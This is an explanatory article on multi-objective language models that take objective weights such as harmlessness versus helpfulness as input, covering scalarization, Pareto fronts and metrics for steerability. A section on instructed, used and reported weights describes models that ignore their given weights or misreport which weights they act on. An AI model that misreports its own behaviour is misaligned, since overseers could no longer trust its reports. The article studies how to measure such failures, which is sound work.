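# Can a model learn to ignore or misreport the objective weights it is given?

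## What does it mean to give a model objective weights?

Objective weights are numbers that specify how much a machine-learning model should count each of several goals when they conflict. For example, a chatbot's developer usually wants answers that are both helpful and harmless, but for some questions no single answer is best on both. Most developers fix the balance during training. Some researchers instead train models that take the balance as an input, so a user can ask for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, then later ask for the reverse. This creates two new ways for the model to fail. It may not act on the weights it is given, and it may misreport the weights it does act on.

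*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) includes three answers from one such model to a question about which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, rabbits, elk, moose and bear, and added that hunting is an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave a shorter list and told the reader to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The weights were given as ordinary text at the front of the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a short description of each objective. Three selected answers prove little about the model in general, but they show what following the weights looks like.

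### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

Formally, the weights are a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as (0.8, 0.2). Each objective also needs a score. If an answer scores r₁ on harmlessness and r₂ on helpfulness, its overall score at weights w₁ and w₂ is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

and the same pattern extends to any number of objectives. Researchers call this linear scalarization: it turns several scores into one by adding them up, each multiplied by its weight.

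A second set of real answers illustrates the arithmetic. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) asked their model, LambdaMix, about manipulation techniques in marketing, at three weightings. The first two number columns below give their scores for each answer, and the other three are calculated from those scores by multiplication.

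| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, all weight on harmlessness | Sum, equal weights | Sum, all weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines (given at harmlessness only) | 4.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 7.65 | 4.7 |
| Explains false scarcity, with a warning (given at equal weights) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.75 | 5.7 |
| Explains price anchoring, with a caveat (given at helpfulness only) | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

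At the two extreme weightings, the model gave the best of its three answers for the weights it was given, but at equal weights it gave the worst. No weights would make that answer the best of the three, because the price-anchoring answer beats it on both scores. This is only one prompt, though, and LambdaMix did much better across the whole test set, where raising an objective's weight generally raised the average score for that objective.

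One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so moving from one point on the front to another that is better on one objective means a loss on at least one other. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives a simple example with three outcomes that score (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0). Choosing the best of them requires further information, which weights supply. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sums are 2, 5 and 8, so the last outcome is best. For a trained model, the scores are averages over many prompts or episodes, and following the weights means landing at or near the point on the front with the highest weighted sum. The same point can have the highest sum over a whole range of weights, so it is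 sometimes correct for a model's answer to stay the same when the weights change.

The effect of the weights also depends on the scales of the scores. If harmlessness scores vary by twenty points between answers and helpfulness scores by two, then under equal weights, differences in the combined score come almost entirely from harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras therefore standardize each score across a group of answers to the same prompt before applying the weights.

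### How training ties behaviour to the weights

A preference-conditioned model is a single model that receives the weights as part of its input and should change its behaviour with them. In the usual notation it is π(y | x, w), the probability of answer y given prompt x and weights w. Training methods differ in detail, but a typical loop runs like this:

1. The training program draws a set of weights, say 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness.
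2. The model answers a prompt with those weights in its input.
3. A separate reward model for each objective, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement, scores the answer. The reward models do not see the weights.
4. The program combines the scores using the same weights it gave the model.
5. A reinforcement-learning update makes answers with high combined scores more likely at those weights, and the program starts again with a new draw.

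Suppose (with invented numbers) that a refusal scores 3 on harmlessness and −1 on helpfulness. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, its reward is 2.2. With the weights swapped, its reward falls to −0.2, while a full answer that scores −1 on harmlessness and 3 on helpfulness gets 2.2. Over many draws of the weights, the model should learn to refuse when given the first weighting and answer when given the second.

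Projects draw weights in different ways. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), many reinforcement-learning agents get new weights for each episode. Lee and colleagues draw weights for each prompt, favouring those on which the current model performs worst.

Karouzos and Aletras tested how much it matters that the fourth step scores answers with the same weights the model receives. In LambdaMix, the weights are not given as text but set the proportions in which the model mixes two adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen base model. When the scoring used the same weights as the mixture, the average harmlessness score moved by 1.98 points between its highest and lowest values as the weights changed. When the researchers varied the mixture in training but always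 scored the answers at half and half, that range shrank to 0.11. When they varied the scoring but held the mixture fixed, it was 0.17. So training has to vary the weights the model receives and score its answers with those same weights.

Even then, training rewards the model only for its answer, not for reading the weights. An answer that does tolerably well at most weights earns a tolerable reward whether or not the model used the weights to produce it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues train one agent with varying weights in its reward but hide those weights from its network. The agent learns whatever behaviour does best on average over the weights, and they use it as their example of an agent that nobody can steer. They also argue that the field's standard measures can score an agent highly even if it is insensitive to its weights.

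### Why one model and not many

The alternative is to train a separate model for each weighting, which works but takes a lot of computation. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, separate models for eleven weightings took eleven training runs and about 102 hours of processor time, while their single conditioned model took about 9 hours. Conditioning doesn't explain the whole gap, since two other single-model methods took about 20 hours each. That is slightly more than the 18.5 hours it took to train one expert per objective and then blend the experts' parameters. Karouzos and Aletras instead count the answers generated during training. They needed 160,000 to train five specialists, which offer five fixed balances, and 32,000 to train one model that accepts any balance.

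The best behaviour at 70/30 probably has a lot in common with the best behaviour at 80/20, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that models trained separately have to learn the common part twice. Sometimes the weights also change too fast for retraining. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) built a game in which an agent mines and sells two ores, and the weights represent the current prices of the ores and fuel. When fuel gets more expensive, a quick trip may no longer be worth it, and the agent has to adjust immediately.

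The saving comes with a drawback. A conditioned model can ignore or misread the weights it is given, which is the source of the problem discussed here. A specialist trained for 80/20 may be badly trained, but it has no weight input to ignore or misread.

### Weights are not target scores

As a weighting, "Be 80% harmless" means that harmlessness counts four times as much as helpfulness. A reader could easily mistake it for a request for a target score, such as 80 out of 100 for harmlessness. The distinction matters because some models do take target scores as input, and much of the evidence on whether networks respond to numbers in their input comes from those models.

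In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on records of past play in video games and simulated robot tasks, labelling each step with the total reward still to come. To use the network, a person names the total they want, and after every step the program subtracts the reward just earned. A network used this way is called a return-conditioned policy. Requested and obtained totals were highly correlated on every task the researchers tried, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong. Reymond and colleagues extend the idea to several objectives, so the request becomes a list of totals, one for each objective, such as (5, 5).

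Language models have their own versions. SteerLM, as Karouzos and Aletras describe it, conditions training on attributes of the response. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores existing answers with reward models, writes the scores into the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce each answer given its scores. Users supply weights, but a formula converts them into target scores, and the model sees the targets instead of the weights. For two objectives, the paper's chosen formula sets the target to the maximum for any objective with a weight of one half or more. For an objective with a lower weight, it doubles the weight to get the target's position in the score range. Weights of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness therefore become targets of maximum harmlessness and helpfulness 40% of the way up its range, while a 50/50 split sets both targets to the maximum.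 If the answers then fail to reflect the user's weights, the fault may lie in the formula rather than the model.

Target scores are much easier to check than weights, because someone who requests 50 and gets 50 knows that the request worked. But a list of targets can be impossible to meet, as a request for the maximum on two conflicting objectives usually is, and a target can legitimately be low. Weights specify only what to give up when objectives conflict, never a low score. Judging a model at 80/20 therefore requires knowing the best that any behaviour could have achieved at those weights. Conditioning fidelity, meaning how closely behaviour follows the instructed weights, is always a comparison with that best. Reliably hitting targets shows that a number in the input can govern a network's behaviour, but not that the network can work out a trade-off from relative importance.

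Some systems use weights in both ways. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put weights in the prompt and reward the weighted sum, but they also add a penalty when the model's average scores differ too much from the weights. A weight of 0.8 is then partly a measure of importance and partly a target score, so results from such a system reflect both abilities without cleanly separating them.

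### Instructed, used and reported weights

So far "the weights" has meant the instructed weights, the numbers someone gives the model. These can differ from the used weights, which the model's choices reveal, and both can differ from the reported weights, which the model says it uses.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure them separately. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had five randomly drawn weights on features such as floor area and ceiling height. The training data included 50 example choices per person but never the weights. The researchers then used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained the models' new choices. These recovered weights tracked the intended ones closely but not exactly, with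 correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighing each feature, which gave a third set of weights to compare. The intended weights differ from instructed weights because they were conveyed through training examples and some were negative, but the same method of comparison works for instructed weights.

Used weights in this sense summarize a pattern in the model's choices. The network need not store these numbers, and if the choices are erratic, no set of weights will describe them well.

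Because the three can differ, at least three failures are possible. The invented figures below list harmlessness first for four models, each given two different instructions.

| Model | Told 80/20: uses | Told 80/20: reports | Told 20/80: uses | Told 20/80: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows and describes its weights correctly | 80/20 | 80/20 | 20/80 | 20/80 |
| Ignores the instruction and repeats it when asked | 80/20 | 80/20 | 80/20 | 20/80 |
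| Follows wrongly, describes itself correctly | 60/40 | 60/40 | 40/60 | 40/60 |
| Follows correctly, describes itself wrongly | 80/20 | 50/50 | 20/80 | 50/50 |

The model that ignores its instruction looks perfect at 80/20 because its fixed habit happens to match the instruction. The failure shows only when the model is given different weights. The model that follows its instruction wrongly gives entirely faithful reports, because report faithfulness compares the reported weights with the weights the model used, not with the weights it was given.

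The repeated instruction is the easiest of these to mistake for self-knowledge. A model whose prompt contains "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" can answer a question about its weights by copying that line, and it would give the same answer even if the line affected nothing else it wrote. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore counts an answer as introspection only if the prompt alone doesn't reveal it. Prompt-conditioned models fail this condition whenever the weights are still in their context. A model like LambdaMix, whose objective weights act through its parameters, would have no such line to copy.

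A model that isn't shown its weights may still guess them. A chatbot could say that it puts harmlessness first only because chatbots generally do. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) treats distinguishing such plausible confabulations from genuine introspection as the central difficulty. Assigning weights at random partly solves this problem because they are hard to guess. For example, nobody could infer from common sense whether Macbeth likes low ceilings, so a model that reports his taste correctly must have learned it from its own training on his choices. It is harder to determine whether the model consults the process that makes the choice or only recalls a fact about itself.

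## When should a change in the weights change the behaviour?

A change in the objective weights should change a model's behaviour only if it changes which behaviour is best. A model that behaves the same way at weights of 45/55 and 55/45 may therefore be ignoring the weights or following them perfectly.

Suppose a chatbot can only refuse everything (A), answer everything in full (B), or answer with care (C). The average scores for harmlessness and helpfulness are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. If harmlessness has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.6 for C. B is best when w is below 0.4, A is best when w is above 0.6, and C is best in between, so a perfect model gives careful answers at both 45/55 and 55/45.

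When w is between 0.4 and 0.6, a model that always chooses C without reading its weights behaves exactly like one that follows them. It earns less only outside that range. At w = 0.8 it earns 0.6 where refusing would earn 0.8, and at w = 1 the shortfall is 0.4. A test that uses only weights between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many weights it includes.

### The best achievable value

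The best achievable value at each weight is the largest of the three sums:

V*(w) = max(w, 1 − w, 0.6)

On a graph this curve falls from 1 to 0.6, runs flat, and climbs back to 1. It is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. This is because each behaviour's value is a straight line in w. At a weighting halfway between two others, a fixed behaviour therefore earns the average of what it earns at those two, which can't exceed the average of the best values there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the same picture for any set of policies, with one line per policy and the best value as the upper surface of all the lines.

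Convexity also limits how a perfect model's behaviour can change. The slope of the curve at any point is the harmlessness score of the best behaviour minus its helpfulness score, and on a convex curve the slope never falls as w rises. Harmlessness can't fall either, because helpfulness would then have to fall at least as far, and the old behaviour would have been better on both. So a perfect model may leave an objective's score unchanged when its weight goes up, but if the score drops, either the model missed the best behaviour at one of the two weightings or the measurement was noisy.

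We also shouldn't expect equal changes in the weights to produce equal changes in behaviour. Lee and colleagues, whose chatbot gave the hunting answers, cite older work showing that evenly spaced weights produce very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

If we replace C with a clumsier careful answer, D = (0.45, 0.45), neither A nor B dominates D, because each scores zero on one objective. But D's weighted score is 0.45 at every weighting, and the better of A and B always has a weighted score of at least 0.5.

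| Weight on harmlessness | A | B | C | D | Best of A, B and C | Best of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | B | B |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.45 | C | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | C | A and B tie |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 | C | A |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | A | A |

With D in place of C, a perfect model answers everything in full until w = 0.5, then refuses everything. This is what the weighted sum rewards, though to a user it looks like a broken control. Researchers call a point on the front "supported" if some weighting makes it best, and D is unsupported.

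Someone may well want an unsupported option. The survey gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, but no prices would give it the highest weighted sum. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three undominated decision rules, where linear weights recover only two and miss the one with the highest value.

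A model can get around this if it can vary its behaviour at random. A chatbot that refuses half of all questions and fully answers the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats D on both objectives. In general, for any unsupported behaviour, some mixture of supported ones has averages at least as good. But the mixture may not be acceptable. The survey notes that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate, and a chatbot that refuses at random behaves quite differently from one that answers carefully, even if its average scores are better.

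Mixing also doesn't give the weights much control. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two earn 0.5, so the weights don't determine which one the model should use. At any other w, either A or B alone earns the most. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that, for policies that may act at random, linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front but sometimes give poor control over which point the learner gets.

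### A common training penalty softens the jumps

So far the perfect model has simply maximized the weighted sum. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and this changes the ideal behaviour. Lee and colleagues give the standard solution. The ideal probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by

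exp(weighted sum ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose A, B and C are each a single possible answer, the original model gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1. At w = 0.5, the ideal model gives C about 58% of the time and A and B about 21% each. At w = 0.6, it gives A and C about 47% each and B about 6%. Its behaviour therefore changes within the range where the unpenalized model's behaviour stays constant. In the other example, the jump from B to A also becomes gradual, and D gets some probability along the way. Constant behaviour between 0.4 and 0.6 would be a mild warning sign in a model trained like this, so an evaluator needs to know about the penalty before deciding what the model should have done.

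### Scoring by the worst shortfall

Developers can also replace the weighted sum with a rule that can select D. The best-known is Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far a behaviour falls short of an ideal point, here (1, 1), on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight and takes the larger result as the behaviour's score. The behaviour with the lowest score is best. At equal weights, A and B each score 0.5 and D scores 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, so D is best. D remains best from about w = 0.35 to w = 0.65.

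The choice of rule changes what counts as following the weights. At 60/40, refusing everything beats D under the weighted sum, by 0.6 to 0.45, but D wins under the Tchebycheff rule, by 0.33 to 0.4, because lower scores are better. A model that gives careful answers at 60/40 is thus following the weights under the Tchebycheff rule but not under the weighted sum. An evaluator has to use the rule the model was meant to optimize.

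If the rule applies to average scores and the model can mix, behaviour changes smoothly with the weights. The best mixture of A and B then refuses with probability exactly w, so at 70/30 the chatbot refuses 70% of questions, whereas the weighted sum would have it refuse all of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the rule's solutions cover the whole front and argue that preferences control them better. Unlike with a weighted sum, however, the result can depend on whether the developer scores averages or single answers. At equal weights, the half-and-half mixture has a worst shortfall of 0.25 on its averages, which beats D. If each answer is scored separately, every refusal and every full answer has a shortfall of 0.5, and D does much better.

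The Tchebycheff rule has worked less well in practice than in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods on a small test problem whose front has unsupported points. Linear weights found only the extreme solutions, and the Tchebycheff rule found several more but not the whole front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, got its most robust results on such fronts with a smoothed version of the rule. That version needs an ideal point that nobody knows in advance, so the training program has to keep a running estimate of it. Optimizing the rule directly also tends to make training oscillate or stall, according to *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*.

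Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, kept the weighted sum but found that it gave a narrow Pareto front. They added a term that rewards the network when its vector of losses points in the same direction as its vector of weights. The weights then serve partly as a target, as in the system by He and colleagues. At 80/20, the added term favours a loss four times as large on the objective with the greater weight, while the weighted sum favours reducing that loss the most. How the network should respond to 80/20 therefore depends on the strength of the added term.

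### Objectives that barely conflict

If one behaviour is best on every objective, it is best at every weighting under either rule. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports such a case from a search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, the search began with two undominated harnesses and ended with one that was best on both objectives.

Language models can come close to this. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way, using answers from a model trained for neither objective. Chance would give 50%. The rankings matched for 26% of pairs when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, which is a strong conflict. They matched for about 44% when the objectives were a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the original post, so those two scores were nearly unrelated and a summary could often do well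 on both. When the researchers used a different scorer for summary quality, their conditioned model wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each weighting. These models had no weight input to ignore, yet they differed only slightly from one another, so most of the sameness in that result comes from the task, not from the model ignoring its weights. Because they did differ slightly, the conditioned model may still be ignoring its weights to a small degree. The agreement figure is a crude guide, since it was almost the same for the original scorer, where the collapse was less complete.

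In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried to predict such cases before training, and also trained a separate model for each weighting. On HelpSteer, a set of human-rated answers, helpfulness and correctness preferred different answers in only 2.7% of pairs, and both scores improved at every weighting tested. With 10% of the weight on helpfulness, helpfulness still rose from 0.621 to 0.702. Helpfulness and concision disagreed in 77% of pairs, and changing their weights produced a clear trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez argue that offering users a dial would be "a false choice" where objectives reinforce each other.

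The researchers' predictions failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. Helpfulness and truthfulness had looked compatible beforehand, but truthfulness scores fell at every weighting. Many answers had become very long and repetitive. When they generated new answers from the same models with repetition suppressed, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. So at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text, and a best-value curve drawn from the first scores would have been wrong.

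### Equal weights on unequal scales

The survey defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective's score adds to the total. This is easy to interpret for a mine, where the unit is a kilogram and the weight is a price, but helpfulness has no natural unit. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) raises this problem by asking what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies.

Suppose the harmlessness scorer gives marks from 0 to 9 and the helpfulness scorer gives marks from 0 to 1. Let h and u be the same marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A nominal 50/50 weighting then rewards

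0.5 × 9h + 0.5 × u = 5 × (0.9h + 0.1u)

and the factor of 5 makes no difference to which answer is best. The user asked for 50/50, and the training program rewarded 90/10.

In the example with A, B and C, the scores become (9, 0), (0, 1) and (5.4, 0.6). Careful answers are now best only when harmlessness has between about 7% and 14% of the nominal weight. Above that range, a perfect model refuses everything. An evaluator who tried 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% would see no change and might conclude that the model can't read its weights, when it reads them correctly and the mistake is in the scoring.

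Rescaling the scores helps, but someone still has to decide that the full range from worst to best on one objective should count as much as the full range on the other. In *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026), a user's request for 80/20 means that the model should fall short of the two specialist models in the ratio 1 to 4. The method looks for training weights that produce that result instead of using the request as the weights.

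### Two gaps between helpfulness and harmlessness

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, identifies two reasons current methods struggle to give users smooth control over helpfulness and harmlessness. The "geometric gap" is the problem with D, that linear weights can't recover trade-offs where the front bends inwards. The "optimization gap" arises because the two objectives require conflicting changes to the model's parameters, which leaves its behaviour fragmented across weightings. Fixing only one gap was not enough in the paper's experiments, so the paper evaluates a method that combines a different scalarization with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly.

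Only the optimization gap is a failure to follow the weights, since a perfect maximizer of the weighted sum would still have the geometric gap. A geometric gap is a little surprising in a language model, because language models sample their answers at random, and mixtures should fill in the front. But Lee and colleagues call that an idealization for any single network. Training on the weighted sum also gives a network little reason to learn a mixture of A and B, because the mixture can at best tie with the better of the two.

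The two gaps need different remedies. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) addresses the optimization gap by adjusting conflicting parameter updates while respecting the user's weights, but better updates would not make D the best choice under a weighted sum. Models trained separately at the same weights can help show which gap is responsible. If they also jump from one extreme to the other, the shape of the front is the more likely cause. If they settle at points in between but the conditioned model doesn't, its training is the more likely cause.

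## How can you measure whether a model follows its weights?

The most direct test is to give the model many different weights and compare each result with the best achievable at those weights. Researchers more often report metrics from multi-objective optimization, a field in which an algorithm produces a set of options and a person picks one. These metrics mostly measure the quality of the whole set and don't account for which weights produced which result, so a model can score well without using its weights.

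### Four common metrics

The chatbot from the earlier example can refuse everything (1, 0), answer everything in full (0, 1) or answer with care (0.6, 0.6), with harmlessness listed first. It could come in three versions. The perfect chatbot follows its weights. The careful chatbot always answers with care. The backwards chatbot answers in full when harmlessness has more than 60% of the weight, refuses when helpfulness has more than 60%, and answers with care in between. The table gives their scores, with the last three columns averaged over all weights from 0 to 1.

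| Chatbot | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best in set | Expected utility, at requested weights | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Careful | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Backwards | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a model's results dominate, relative to a reference point. With two objectives, each result forms a rectangle with the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover. From a reference point of (0, 0), careful answers cover 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other two behaviours add nothing, because each scores zero on one objective. Moving the reference point to (−0.1, −0.1) raises the careful chatbot's hypervolume to 0.49 and that of the perfect and backwards chatbots to 0.57. But no reference point can separate those two, because they produce the same three results.

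Expected utility is the average weighted sum over a range of weights. The usual definition takes the best result in the set S at each weighting w:

average over w of [ max over v in S of (w · v) ]

where w · v is the weighted sum of the scores v. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) presents this as a metric for solution sets, where it makes sense because a user can pick the best option. A conditioned model picks for the user, and may pick badly. The backwards chatbot gets the full 0.76, although its users get only 0.28. The guide also describes maximal utility loss, the most a user could lose by having only this set to choose from. For the backwards chatbot that loss is zero.

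Some newer work uses the result at the requested weights instead. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, do this for simulated humanoid robots, and Karouzos and Aletras do it for language models. It's worth calculating both versions, because together they split a model's total shortfall into two parts:

best achievable − obtained = (best achievable − best in set) + (best in set − obtained)

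The first part is the loss from behaviours the model never produces, and the second is the loss from producing behaviours at the wrong weights. The careful chatbot loses 0.16, all in the first part, and the backwards chatbot loses 0.48, all in the second. Even the corrected version of expected utility mixes overall ability with responsiveness to the weights, so a very capable model that ignores its weights can score higher than a weak one that follows them.

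Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring results, summed over the objectives. A lower score is meant to be better, because closely spaced results give users a finer choice. But a model can also easily get an excellent score by ignoring the weights, because its results are then nearly the same at every weighting.

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the list of weights with that of the list of scores, and equals 1 when the two directions match. The careful chatbot scores equally on both objectives, so its similarity never falls below 0.71, and its average is close to that of the perfect chatbot. The perfect chatbot falls short of 1 because the metric treats the weights as target proportions. The metric also doesn't show which objective a chatbot favors too much. If a user asks for equal weights, too much harmlessness and too much helpfulness can get the same score.

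Real models can also have a high hypervolume without following weights. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's comparisons, two models with no weight input had hypervolumes of 0.732 and 0.724, while three methods that do receive weights scored between 0.691 and 0.710. Task success can mislead too. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports that when the weight on a requested route becomes very large, the robot's success rate returns to its unsteered level because the weighted-sum method has stopped following the request.

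### A test against agents that can't read weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the standard metrics on agents that definitely ignore weights. They used three games, each with three objectives:

- MOBA, a simplified battle arena in which two teams of five gain experience, destroy towers and try not to die.
- Snake, in which many snakes share a grid, eat food or the remains of other snakes, and try not to collide.
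- Tetris, with rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.

The researchers trained the conditioned agent with a multi-objective version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The baselines were an ordinary PPO agent trained on a single reward and the agent described earlier, whose network never saw the varying weights used in its reward. The researchers trained 30 agents of each kind in each game and selected the best runs by task performance and equally weighted return. They then evaluated the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors, running a batch of episodes for each.

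| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| MOBA | Weights hidden | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | Receives weights | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Weights hidden | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake | Receives weights | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
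| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Weights hidden | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Receives weights | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

Hypervolume and expected utility both rank ordinary PPO first in MOBA and Snake, even though it has no weight input. Cosine similarity is slightly higher for the conditioned agent in MOBA and Tetris, and tied in Snake. Sparsity gives the conditioned agent the worst score every time.

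In the MOBA experiment, the researchers rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values, so the highest possible hypervolume was 1.1³, or about 1.331. PPO scored 1.3302, so it must have come close to the best observed score on all three objectives at once. The objectives therefore barely conflicted among the results these agents achieved, and a user would have done better with PPO at almost any weighting. The metrics correctly reflected PPO's advantage, but they didn't measure whether the agent could be steered.

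The agent with hidden weights is a fairer comparison, since it also trained with varying weights. Its hypervolume is close to the conditioned agent's in MOBA, but the conditioned agent's is more than three times as high in the other two games. So hypervolume can show that the weights had an effect, but not whether it was the right one.

The researchers proposed measuring this with Spearman's rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with the weight, 0 if there is no consistent ordering and −1 if the score always falls. In Tetris, the correlation was 0.87 for clearing several lines, 0.73 for quick drops and 0.70 for rotation. In MOBA, it was 0.74 for experience, 0.52 for staying alive and only 0.06 for towers. Snake had both the highest correlation, 0.96 for avoiding collisions, and the lowest, −0.66 for eating remains. Its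 correlation for food was −0.16.

The researchers suspect that the reward design caused the −0.66 correlation. A snake gets 0.01 for eating remains and loses 1 for a collision, so the weight on remains must be 100 times the weight on collisions for eating once to offset one collision. The study reports only selected runs, so it doesn't show how much these correlations vary between training runs.

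With three objectives, even a perfect agent may not get a correlation of 1 on this test. When one weight rises from one vector to the next, the other two can change in any proportion, which may lower the first objective's score. Huang and colleagues avoid this by changing one weight while keeping the others in fixed proportion to each other. Then a perfect agent's score on the chosen objective can't fall as its weight rises.

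### Why rank correlation isn't enough

Suppose an evaluator sets one objective's weight to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and gets average scores of 2.00, 2.10, 2.05, 2.20 and 2.15. The scores rank 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, while perfect ordering would be 1 to 5. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is

1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

This is weak evidence of good control. The span, the difference between the highest and lowest score, is only 0.20. If separate models trained for the same weights have a span of 2.0, this model covers a tenth of the available range. The score also falls twice as the weight rises. With only five points, putting the same scores in random order would give a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in fifteen.

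He et al. report a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 for their conditioned language model in two tests. They apply Kendall's correlation, which counts correctly ordered pairs, to the angle of the reward vector. The separately trained models they compared it with also scored 1.00, so the measure couldn't distinguish the two approaches. When Karouzos and Aletras implemented the same method in their own training setup, its helpfulness score spanned only 0.19 and its harmlessness score 0.15. Over ten steps, helpfulness had six reversals and harmlessness had four, while a score that varied at random would average five. The two papers used different models and training algorithms, so this doesn't refute the original result, but perfect ordering in one setup doesn't guarantee control in another.

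Span can overstate how well a model follows its weights. Because span is never negative, noise alone will produce some. If a model's true score never changes, eleven noisy measurements of it will typically have a span of about three times their standard error. A model can also get a wide span by performing unnecessarily badly when an objective's weight is low. On maths problems with formatting constraints, Karouzos and Aletras found that a system routing between expert models had an accuracy span of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix. The routing system's extra span came from lower accuracy, and its hypervolume was worse.

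Reversals are the easiest of the three to overinterpret. Karouzos and Aletras count any fall larger than a millionth, so noise can produce reversals even when a model has correctly levelled off. It would be better to count only falls larger than the variation between repeated measurements at the same weights.

### Other recent measures

*GraphAllocBench* uses an ordering score, which is Spearman's correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no association. A network can do well on hypervolume and poorly on this score. On one large problem with five objectives, a graph-based network had a hypervolume of 33.7 million and an ordering score of 0.54, while a simpler network had 7.9 million and 0.82. The graph-based network found much better allocations, but the weights had almost no consistent influence on which one it chose.

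Huang and colleagues measure how steeply each objective's score rises with its weight. They average the slopes between neighbouring points, but because the points are evenly spaced, the middle scores cancel out and the result is the last score minus the first, divided by the difference between their weights. In the five-point example it is 0.15. They also report rank accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, which is 0.8 in the example and would be about 0.5 by chance.

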